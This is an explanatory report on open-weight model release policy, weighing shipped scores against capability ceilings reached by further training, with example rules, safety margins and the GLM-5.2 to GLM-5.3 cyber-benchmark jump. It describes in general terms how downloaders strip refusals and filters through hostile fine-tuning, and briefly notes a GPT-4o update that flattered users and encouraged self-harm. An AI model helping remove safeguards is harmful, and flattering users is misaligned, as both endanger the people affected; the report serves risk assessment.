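# Deciding whether to release an open-weight model from what it can do after further training

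## Open weights and why a release decision needs two scores

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion of them. Developers who keep their weights private instead offer access through a chat application or an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the developer's servers.

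The term "open weights" is narrower than "open source". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most publicly released models come without their training code and data, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot reproduce its training.

Before a release, careful developers test a model for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The result applies to the model as released. But people who download the weights can train them further, and the trained version may do far better on the same test. A developer therefore has to consider two scores, one before further training and one after, and needs a rule for what to do when they differ widely.

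### What a download allows

The simplest use of downloaded weights is to run them, on a rented machine or on one's own, where sensitive data can stay on the premises. Bengio and colleagues also list adaptations that open weights make possible, including models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the people doing this work could not have trained one from scratch. Running the largest models still requires substantial hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, puts the minimum for that model at 217 GB and calls the hurdle brutal.

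A downloader can also strip out the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and hosted services add filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. The filters are separate from the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) can undo it. According to the paper's literature review, the best defences added after a model's initial training have survived only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights) of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them. Removing harmful material from the initial training data works better, but the paper says an attack of several thousand steps may still take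 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 under which every model meant for open release would be tested without the hosted service's guardrails. The article adds that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

Further training can add ability as well as take away restraint, and how much it adds depends on who does it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, sort downloaders into four groups:

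- ordinary users, who do not touch the weights and rely on published tricks
- skilled developers with a single machine and freely available fine-tuning tools
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors with money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's own

A professional team can alter a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The average downloader is therefore a poor guide to the fine-tuning budget, which is the compute, data, skill and time that an evaluator assumes a downloader can spend on further training.

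### Why there is no recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later and that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but it could not have changed the copies people already had.

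Hosting platforms can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can also release a repaired version, but cannot make people who have built on the old one switch to it. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that if attackers retrained the model after release, the company could not add safeguards or revoke access. Z.ai conceded much the same about GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

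Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, whereas a developer that delays by mistake loses time. The result of the pre-release test also has to stay valid whatever people do to the weights in later years, with training methods and data that may not exist on release day.

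### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

Much of the ability that downloaders can add to a model comes from teaching it to act. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward based on how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. For a long time, this meant that a language model gave one response to a prompt and received a score for it. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model works through a whole task instead. It takes an action, such as running a command or searching the web, receives the result, and chooses the next action, until it finishes or runs out of time.

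*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) states the difference formally. The older method maximises the expected reward r(a) of one response a. The agentic method maximises the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all the steps t of a task, where sₜ is the state of the environment, aₜ is the model's action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum covers the whole task, an early step such as reading the right file can earn credit for a success forty steps later. This gives the model an incentive to plan, check its work and recover from errors, which a single-response reward does not directly teach.

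Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) applied this process to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model built to follow instructions in conversation, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Each training task consisted of a bug report and a sealed-off copy of the buggy software. The model typed commands to list files, search the code and edit lines, and the computer returned the output of each command. When the model ended its attempt, automatic tests checked the software. The reward was 1 if the repair passed and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty for long attempts. The model made ten attempts at each problem, and training adjusted its weights to favour the attempts that scored above the average of the ten.

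The model initially scored 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made of real software problems. Fine-tuning on 6,548 of its own successful attempts raised the score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%, all without examples from a stronger model.

Some of that increase was probably ability already in the weights. The original model's main fault was that it followed instructions poorly and wrote badly formatted commands, which the computer could not execute. Before the further training, it still solved 31% of the problems in at least one of ten attempts. An evaluator who saw only the 11% would have mistaken poor tool use for weak programming ability.

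Other training methods can widen the gap further. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model that scored below 10% on the same test, to imitate recorded work sessions of two newer models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. This raised its score to 57.8%, and agentic reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. Most of the gain came from imitating newer models, so what a released model can do after further training may keep improving as better models to imitate appear.

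Fixing bugs is not dangerous in itself, but the same loop works for any task where a computer can check success automatically, including breaking into software. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, and Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every gain over the previous version to training after the base model was complete. Unlike the two Qwen models, GLM-5.3 was already a capable agent when it was released. The developer of such a model has already done much of the agentic training, so the gains left for others to make are probably in tasks the developer left out.

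### Five quantities and three rules

A developer that hosts its model can test roughly what people will use, because it decides which version runs and can monitor how it is used. With open weights, others can fine-tune the model, so the version the developer tests is one of many that will exist. Tse and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should assess what a well-resourced downloader could get the model to do through fine-tuning, instead of what it does as released. Few developers have published such an assessment. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests done before release.

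The table lists the quantities a release rule uses. The example values are invented and describe a model that scores 15 out of 100 on a test of a dangerous ability as shipped, and 44 after further training.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Shipped score | The model's result on a test in the form in which the developer releases it | 15 |
| C | Trained ceiling | The best result on the same test after further training within a stated fine-tuning budget | 44 |
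| G | Gap | C − S | 29 |
| T | Capability threshold | The level at or above which a developer or regulator will not allow unrestricted release | 50 |
| E | Comparator | The existing model against which an evaluator measures the new one; in formulas, its score | 40 |

All five values must be on the same scale for the subtractions to be meaningful. Putting T on that scale takes some work because developers often describe a threshold in words, as a kind of help a model could give an attacker, and someone then has to decide which test score corresponds to that description.

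Comparing a new model with existing ones is part of assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The result can depend on which of the new model's two scores is used. In the experiment by Golubev and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b scored 23% as released. The Qwen model scored well below that as released (11%) and well above it after further training (39%).

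Three rules turn these quantities into a condition on release, and for each rule someone must choose one more number. One rule uses a safety margin m to allow for ability that the evaluator failed to draw out, another uses an allowance a, and the third uses a maximum gap g.

- Rule one: release the weights only if the trained ceiling plus the safety margin is below the threshold, C + m < T.
- Rule two: release the weights only if the trained ceiling exceeds the comparator by no more than the allowance, C − E ≤ a.
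- Rule three: require staged access if the gap is larger than the set size, G > g.

OpenAI asked itself questions similar to the first two before it released gpt-oss. For the invented model, suppose the margin is 8, the allowance is 5 and the maximum gap is 20. Rule one blocks the release because 44 plus the margin is 52, which is over the threshold of 50. Rule two allows it because the model exceeds its comparator by 4 points, which is within the allowance. Rule three requires the developer to proceed in stages because the gap of 29 is over the limit. An evaluator who measured only the shipped score would have used 15 instead of 44, found that the model easily met the first two rules, and had no gap to calculate.

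A rule has to tell the developer whether to release the weights to everyone, release the model in stages, or withhold it. A staged release might start with vetted partners, then move to a hosted service, and finally offer the weights for download. Tse and colleagues match these decisions to three zones of risk: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspension. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving selected security partners access on 14 August 2026 and publishing the weights two weeks later.

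No single inequality is enough to choose between an open download, a staged release and withholding the model. If a model fails rule one or rule two, the developer can't release it as an open download but still has to choose between staging the release and withholding it. Rule three requires a staged release but doesn't specify when the stages end. The last stage is normally the open download, so whoever applies the rule also has to say what evidence would justify it.

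## What a trained-ceiling figure must state before it can decide a release

All three rules depend on the trained ceiling, the third through the gap. Yet two careful evaluators can report different ceilings for the same weights, because each chose the tests and each stopped training at some point. For the invented model of the last section, "the trained ceiling is 44" is too little to decide anything. A usable statement would read more like this:

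> A small team spent $100,000 training the model further over a month, with no stronger model for it to imitate. The model then solved 44% of 200 tasks it had not trained on (95% interval 37% to 51%). This was 29 points above its score as shipped, and 12 of those points came from removing refusals.

A change to any of those details could change the decision.

### The ceiling rises with the budget

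C(b) is the best score anyone could reach with a budget b. A team with more money can always do what a poorer team did, so C(b) never falls as b grows. A release rule uses one point on this curve, but the person applying it also needs to know how steeply the curve rises there.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured the low-compute end of such a curve. They turned Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a public coding model, into a hacking agent and tested it on puzzles from a high-school competition, each solved by finding a hidden string. They assumed an attacker with eight hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI training, and no outside help. Within those limits, the attacker could raise the agent's score by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

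The study covers five ways an attacker can use computing time. Before attacking a real target, the attacker can train the model on its own successful attempts or have it redesign the agent's workflow. During the attack, the attacker can run more attempts, allow more steps in each attempt, or have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. Only the first method changes the weights, but a downloader can combine them. A report of a ceiling figure must therefore state how much computing power the agent had during the test as well as during training.

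Additional attempts help less and less. Wei and colleagues note that the success rate R often follows the curve R ≈ exp(−c/kᵈ), where k is the number of attempts and c and d are positive constants fitted to the data. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, the agent succeeds 37% of the time with one attempt, 61% with four, 78% with sixteen and 88% with sixty-four, so each fourfold increase adds less than the one before. An evaluator has to test several budgets to see this flattening and estimate what the next increase would add.

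A score that counts the best of ten attempts also applies only where an attacker can retry. An attacker can study a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures, in which case the score exaggerates the danger.

GLM-5.3's results also depend on budget. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which the model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack, it succeeded at 105 with two hours per task and 130 with six, according to Z.ai's model card.

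### Whose budget it is

The four groups in the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, from ordinary users up to actors with a developer's resources, narrow the choice of b. But "professional team" could still mean $50,000 and a week or $5 million and a year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes the attacker more exactly. Before testing, the evaluator rates the assumed attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

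| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it settles in a ceiling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing applications | Invents methods new to the field | Whether the evaluator retrains the weights |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Mastery of the field | Which steps the attacker needs help with |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a few | An institution of 100 or more | How much work can run in parallel |
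| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities of the attacker's own | Which hardware and data the evaluator may use |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How much training and how many attempts to pay for |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | How long the team may keep improving the agent |

An attacker profile can combine high technical skill with little money. The attacker in Wei and colleagues' study needs to be at the fourth of five tiers of technical sophistication, where people start to alter weights, but renting one chip for eight hours falls well within the lowest financial tier. Zhang puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning, of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, at $1 million to $10 million.

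Zhang describes two example attackers, neither skilled enough to retrain a model. One is a graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, with less than $1,000 and several months. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, which wants results within a week. If the weights are open, however, both could download a version that a more skilled person had trained and published. The training budget should therefore be based on the most capable party likely to share its work, and the test-time budget on the person who would carry out the attack.

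It is hard to tell how many people share such work. At one count, Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, against 410,074 downloads in the previous month. The page doesn't list versions that people trained and kept private.

Zhang wants evaluators to fix the profile in advance, because an evaluator who has already seen the curve can pick a budget that puts the score just below the threshold. Medical researchers register their analysis before a trial for the same reason. Under Zhang's proposal, developers would publish their profiles in their safety policies, and an outside body would audit the tests against them. That body could also keep a public, time-stamped register.

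Developers fell far short of this in April 2026, when Zhang surveyed the twelve that had published policies. One of them, Magic, had described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote "well-resourced" without naming a sum, and some described no attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, mostly had no published policy.

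The evaluator should add two things to the taxonomy. Its financial tiers are based mainly on what past terrorists and criminals spent, but a sum that buys a modest training run today may buy a much larger one in three years, while the downloaded copies are still in use. The figure should therefore state the computing power as well as the price. The taxonomy also has no attribute for access to a stronger model to imitate, which accounted for most of the gain in the SWE-Master experiment. Wei and colleagues excluded such help because it makes it harder to tell how much of the danger comes from the model under test. Excluding it is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but an evaluator who does so will probably underestimate what downloaders can build.

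### What two months added to GLM-5.2

Z.ai has supplied the best public evidence about the expensive end of the curve. It released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. The two share a base model, which is the network as it stands after its initial training on huge amounts of text and code, and differ in their post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and work as an agent. These are some of the scores in Z.ai's model card:

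| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4 | 54.4 | 30.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete long tasks at a command line | 4.6 | 28.3 | 23.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Do software engineering work | 46.2 | 66.9 | 20.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Work with many software tools | 59.9 | 73.0 | 13.1 |
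| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions | 54.7 | 62.5 | 7.8 |
| CyberGym | Find flaws in source code and trigger them | 77.2 | 84.5 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks at a command line | 81.0 | 88.2 | 7.2 |

On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 had completed 29 tasks with two hours each and 39 with six, so GLM-5.3 more than tripled both counts.

GLM-5.2 scored 24 on ExploitBench as shipped. Within two months, a model built on the same base scored 54. For comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 on CAISI's own version of the test. Anthropic had kept that model from general release because of its hacking ability. The shipped score accurately measured GLM-5.2 but was a poor guide to what its base model could become.

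The comparison shows what an actor with a developer's resources can do. It doesn't show whether anyone outside Z.ai could have produced the same gain, and it is little guide to what a team with $100,000 could do. According to Z.ai's documentation, some of the training tasks would take an experienced engineer several days. AI agents built many of the practice environments and another agent tested whether each task was solvable, but the process still took a meaningful amount of human work. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists the training data as undisclosed. The commentator Nathan Lambert argues in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026) that a rival can't easily copy such environments or the systems that run them at scale. But he also describes a growing trade in training environments between data companies and Chinese developers, and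 a well-funded downloader might buy from the same sellers.

It is also unclear where the training started. Neither the model card nor the documentation identifies the checkpoint, the saved weights from which Z.ai began. DeepLearning.AI writes that Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.2 itself. Z.ai says that the models share a base, which would be equally true if it had returned to the base model and repeated the post-training on a larger scale. Z.ai's earlier technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), treats the base model and post-training as separate stages. CAISI downloaded and tested the finished GLM-5.2, and a downloader who started training from that file might have gained more or less than Z.ai did. The 30 points on ExploitBench are therefore evidence about GLM-5.2's trained ceiling, but not a measurement of it.

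Z.ai had added data and practice environments for finding vulnerabilities, and expected the model to get better at finding them. According to the documentation, the company was surprised by how fast the ability grew with more training, and that the model formed plans for complete attacks. If the people running the training can misjudge its effect, an outside evaluator's forecast needs a wide margin for error.

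### The gap depends on the test

With a maximum gap of 20 points, the ExploitBench result would trigger the third rule, but the CyberGym result would not. One reason is that GLM-5.2 already solved 77% of CyberGym, leaving at most 23 points to gain. The rise to 84.5% looks small but removed about a third of the remaining failures. A decision-maker should ask for at least one dangerous-ability test on which the shipped model still scores low.

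The gains also depended on what the training targeted. GMI Cloud's *GLM-5.3 Ships as the Strongest Coding Model Among Open-Weight Labs* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells access to the model, reports two outside tests where GLM-5.3 did no better than its predecessor. The two models roughly tied on Vending-Bench 2, a long task outside Z.ai's training focus. In a search for one type of access-control flaw, run by the security company Semgrep, the score fell from 26.8% to 23.8%. Semgrep was repeating that test, so the drop may not hold. Still, an evaluator who trains a model on ordinary programming and then tests it on attacks may find a low ceiling because the training didn't target attacks.

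An average score can also hide the outcome that matters most. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. Z.ai gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a score of 32.2. But according to DeepLearning.AI, when the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it never reached the last step on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest proprietary models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. If a policy's threshold is a complete attack, the evaluator has to count complete attacks rather than rely on an average that includes partial credit.

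Tests of single skills do not measure how well a model can combine them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore runs two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow tasks measure particular skills at four levels of difficulty, and its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to complete a long attack from start to finish. Agentic training is meant to improve this kind of sustained work, so a ceiling measured only on narrow tasks could miss much of what the training adds.

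### Removed refusals and added skill

A model can fail a dangerous task because it refuses or because it doesn't know how. Further training can fix either, at very different prices. To separate them, an evaluator needs a third score, R, from a version with its refusals removed and nothing else added. The gap then splits in two:

C − S = (R − S) + (C − R)

The invented model scores 15 as shipped, 27 without refusals and 44 after full training. Removing refusals accounts for 12 points of the gap and added skill for 17. Because removing refusals is cheap and one person can share the result with everyone, 27 is the score to expect soon after release. Reaching 44 takes the stated budget. The split can also determine whether the model passes the third rule, since the whole gap of 29 exceeds the limit of 20 but the 17 points of added skill do not. A policy that sets a maximum gap must state whether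 it counts the whole gap or only the added skill.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how the request looked. CAISI found that it refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had up to 300 turns to develop an attack. Refusals therefore probably did little to hold down its score of 24.4, and the later rise to 54.4 must be mostly skill. The same can't be assumed for biology, where CAISI tested only whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. CAISI left the refusal training in place in every model it tested, so it has no value of R for GLM-5.2.

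Some skills that seem new after further training may already have been in the weights, as was probably the case for the Qwen model that Golubev and colleagues trained. Training a model to do reliably what it already does occasionally is likely to take fewer resources than teaching it something it has never done. An evaluator can roughly distinguish the two cases by giving the version without refusals many attempts at each task.

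### The width of the error and the size of the margin

A measured ceiling is a lower bound on the true one. The true ceiling is the best result that any training method within the budget could reach, and the evaluator has tried only a few. If the best of those reaches 44, then 44 is possible, but an untried method might still reach 50. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

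The measured figure can exceed the true one if the model trained on the test tasks, or if the evaluator ran many versions and reported the luckiest result. Wei and colleagues guarded against the first problem by developing their agent on 54 tasks and testing it on 36 held-out tasks. An evaluator can address the second by running the winning version once more on fresh tasks.

When a test has few tasks, chance alone can move a score by many points. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. The interval is about 2 points each way for GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and about 16 points each way for a score near 50% on a 36-task test.

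The test set-up also adds error. CAISI measured 21.4 for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, while Z.ai reported 24.4. CAISI rebuilt the test in its own software, and Z.ai's method counts everything the model achieved on a task across three runs. On mathematics tests, CAISI's scores for the same model fell by 5 to 10% when it left out a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The set-up alone may explain a 3-point difference between two evaluators, but that difference is far too small to explain a 30-point rise.

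The safety margin m in the first rule has to cover all this. For the invented model, an evaluator could build it up from the evidence:

1. *Chance.* With 200 tasks and a score of 44%, the standard error is 3.5 points. Multiplying by 1.645, which leaves a 5% chance that luck alone has made the score look too low by more than this, gives about 6 points.
2. *Unspent budget.* Suppose the evaluator measured 38 after spending $25,000, 41 after $50,000 and 44 after $100,000. Each doubling added 3 points. If the assumed attacker has $400,000, two more doublings add 6.

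The margin is then 12 instead of the 8 assumed earlier, so with a threshold of 50 the model would need a measured ceiling below 38 to pass. The second step assumes the curve keeps rising at the same rate, which is cautious if returns are diminishing but too optimistic if an ability appears suddenly.

Neither step accounts for better training methods, or better models to imitate, that appear after the release. To estimate their effect, an evaluator can take several open models released a year or more ago, measure the ceiling each would have received with the methods of its time, and compare it with the best score anyone has since reached by training the same model. The larger differences suggest how much to add to the ceiling.

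We have only part of one such comparison for GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no cyber results for it, so there is no trained ceiling from June to compare with the August score. An evaluator who relied on the score of the model as shipped would have needed a margin of at least 30 points on ExploitBench to cover what Z.ai did next. Training the model first would have reduced that margin by an unknown amount.

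A margin of 30 with a threshold of 50 would block every model with a measured ceiling of 20 or more. A decision-maker who finds that too strict can assume a less capable attacker, but should then state that the decision doesn't cover anyone with a developer's resources. The decision-maker can instead look for better evidence about attackers with those resources, which developers may already have. If a company is training a successor on the same base model when it releases the weights, it can test the unfinished successor and use its score as a minimum for what a rival with similar resources could reach.

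## Treating the trained ceiling as the released capability

Rule one lets a developer publish the weights only if the trained ceiling plus the safety margin is below the capability threshold, C + m < T. The shipped score does not affect the decision, so a model that refuses every dangerous request and scores zero on release day still fails if an evaluator can train it past the threshold. The rule also does not account for how useful the model is or what other models can already do.

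### The procedure

1. *Fix the threshold and the budget.* For each dangerous ability, the developer writes down the test, the threshold T and the fine-tuning budget of the assumed attacker before anyone sees a score.
2. *Measure the ceiling.* The evaluator removes the refusals, spends the budget on training the model for the dangerous task, and runs the best version on fresh tasks with the tools an attacker would have.
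3. *Add the margin.* It covers chance, unspent budget and methods the evaluator didn't try.
4. *Compare.* The sum has to be below the threshold for every ability on the list. A low score in biology doesn't make a hacking tool safer.
5. *Record the result.* The record gives the budget, the methods tried (including those that failed), the three numbers, the decision, and the changes that would call for a new test.

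Suppose the threshold is 60 and the margin is 5, and two evaluators assume different training budgets, neither of them obviously wrong. The first assumes $100,000 and measures a ceiling of 52. Adding the margin gives 57, so the developer may publish the weights. If each doubling of the budget adds 3 points, the second evaluator, who assumes $200,000, measures a ceiling of 55. Adding the margin gives 60, so the developer must block the release.

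For this reason, the record should also give the break-even budget, the lowest budget at which the model fails, which here is $200,000. A regulator who worries about a richer attacker than the developer considered can then see that the decision would change.

Tse and colleagues say developers should test again after a material change in the training data, the post-training methods, the architecture, the model's tool use and agent abilities, or how the developer releases it. A developer whose model fails can also alter it and retry. Each retry is another opportunity to get a low score by chance, so the record should include the number of attempts.

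Few developers have published enough to fill in such a record. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open weights and looked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

### Why the evaluator trains the model first

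A determined user can remove the refusals and filters that lower a shipped model's score. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this laborious. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified image generators have become the most common tool for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A test of the shipped model therefore measures a version that the most worrying users probably won't run.

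The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, calling worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open releases. The institute's researchers identified two techniques as the most important: curating the training data to reduce the risk, and full-access audits, in which testers can alter the weights, to measure the risk that remains. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model past the company's own thresholds, and METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the method.

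Tests of shipped models may also become less informative as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with their safeguards intact and with them removed. The difference in dangerous ability grew with model size. The full gap could be larger, because these models are now old and the researchers removed safeguards without trying to add skill.

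Some developers test a model with its refusals removed and call the result a worst case. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the altered models gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. The company based its decision on that comparison. But training a model to comply is different from training it to be good at the task. The published description fits R, the score without refusals, better than it fits C, the trained ceiling that rule one requires.

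It is harder to say how to measure C well. Casper and colleagues list other ways to change a model's behaviour, such as pruning it, merging it with another model, or compressing it. Safeguards that withstand one kind of attack can fail against another, and nobody has established which attacks an evaluator must try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from an international group of researchers, supports malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment, but adds that how to make the estimate rigorous remains unclear. A measured ceiling is only a lower bound on what a downloader could extract, so Tse and colleagues go too far when they say that simulated attacks give tighter upper bounds.

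### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 builds a whole risk-management process on this argument. It accompanies a general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, from which it takes two kinds of boundary. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, in areas such as cyber offence and biological threats. Yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. To judge where an open model stands, the developer considers four dimensions:

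- *Deployment environment* is the setting in which the model runs and the oversight it has there. A hosting company can enforce its settings and watch how people use the model. After a download, the same model may run in a hospital or on a private server that nobody monitors.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could trigger harm, from a criminal to an operating error. An open release reaches every kind of user at once, from the amateur to the well-funded team, and the developer can't admit some and exclude others.
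- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes a harmful scenario possible. Abilities without which an attack would fail matter most.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. Better network defences raise it, and so do checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The framework's central claim is that evaluators should judge an open model's enabling capability by the "upper envelope" of what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, and a hosted model's by what it can do as its provider runs it.

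A release crosses the threshold when its environment, its likely attackers and its capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues leave this to an overall judgement and give no formula, so a developer applying rule one has to choose the number T.

An open-weight model should also count as dangerous at a lower as-released capability than a hosted one. A hosting company can prevent some harm by banning accounts and limiting use. With open weights, those controls are gone and more people can modify the model.

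This argument contains two separate reasons, and a developer who doesn't keep them apart will count one of them twice. Suppose the model with a ceiling of 52 scores 30 as shipped, so the gap is 22. With a margin of 5 and a threshold of 60, the condition C + m < T is the same as requiring a shipped score S below 60 − 22 − 5 = 33. Requiring a shipped score below 33 is no stricter than applying the threshold of 60 to the ceiling, because 33 is just 60 with the gap and margin subtracted. Measuring the ceiling already accounts for the fact that people can fine-tune the model.

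After releasing the weights, the developer can no longer monitor or recall the model, even if the evaluator measured the ceiling perfectly. That can justify lowering the threshold T. If the developer lowers T from 60 to 55, the model with a total of 57 fails.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for versions others may make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Full open release, with documentation and monitoring of its effects |
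| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers or through an API while the evaluation continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line in some domain | The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The green condition is the closest to rule one, since it covers modified versions as well as the original. But the zones need two cut-offs, and rule one sets only one. If a total of 60 marks the red line, someone still has to decide whether 57 is green or yellow. Yellow also poses a problem specific to open weights. Identity checks, API filters and oversight of use can make a risk tolerable while the developer hosts the model, but they all stop working once it publishes the weights. If the model is found to be red after release, the developer can only help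 others prepare for the consequences.

Because the judgement takes resilience into account, a model that is too dangerous to release this year may be acceptable next year, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Thinking Machines makes the same point about models it holds back. A developer can reconsider a decision not to release a model by raising T, but should first have evidence that defences have improved.

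The framework covers more than rule one. It lists the benefits of openness, including independent scrutiny and wider access to research, and recommends comparing the model with existing ones as well as running the worst-case test. It also recommends that developers review the cumulative effect of successive releases, since small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

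### Objections to the rule

Nearly any model would fail rule one if the training budget were large enough. A team with unlimited computing power could keep training a harmless model until it became dangerous, or discard the weights and start again, so applying the rule to such a team would ban open weights altogether. The budget therefore needs a limit, based on both what an attacker could spend and what it would cost the attacker to do equally well without the model. Evaluators learn little about the weights by spending more than that second amount.

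One reply is to count only what the weights save an attacker. Suppose it would cost $400,000 to reach the threshold from the new model, $450,000 from the best existing open model, and $80 million from scratch. The new weights would save the attacker over 99% of the cost of starting from scratch, but only 11% of the cost of starting from the existing model.

Whether a model passes depends on the baseline. Comparing it with what an attacker could build from nothing makes the rule absolute, because the result doesn't depend on what other developers have published. This baseline also keeps the evaluator from blaming the weights for capability that comes entirely from the attacker's work. If the baseline is what the attacker could build from an existing model, the rule tests marginal risk, and a dangerous release can pass because another came before it.

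Another objection is that the rule holds the developer responsible for the trainer's work. In the SWE-Master experiment, most of a coding model's gain came from imitating newer models, so its original developer could fairly say that others supplied the skill. European rules partly account for this. Tse and colleagues write that, under the EU's code of practice, anyone who significantly changes a general-purpose model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the modified version. This can give legal duties to a company that fine-tunes in public, but it won't restrain an anonymous attacker. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

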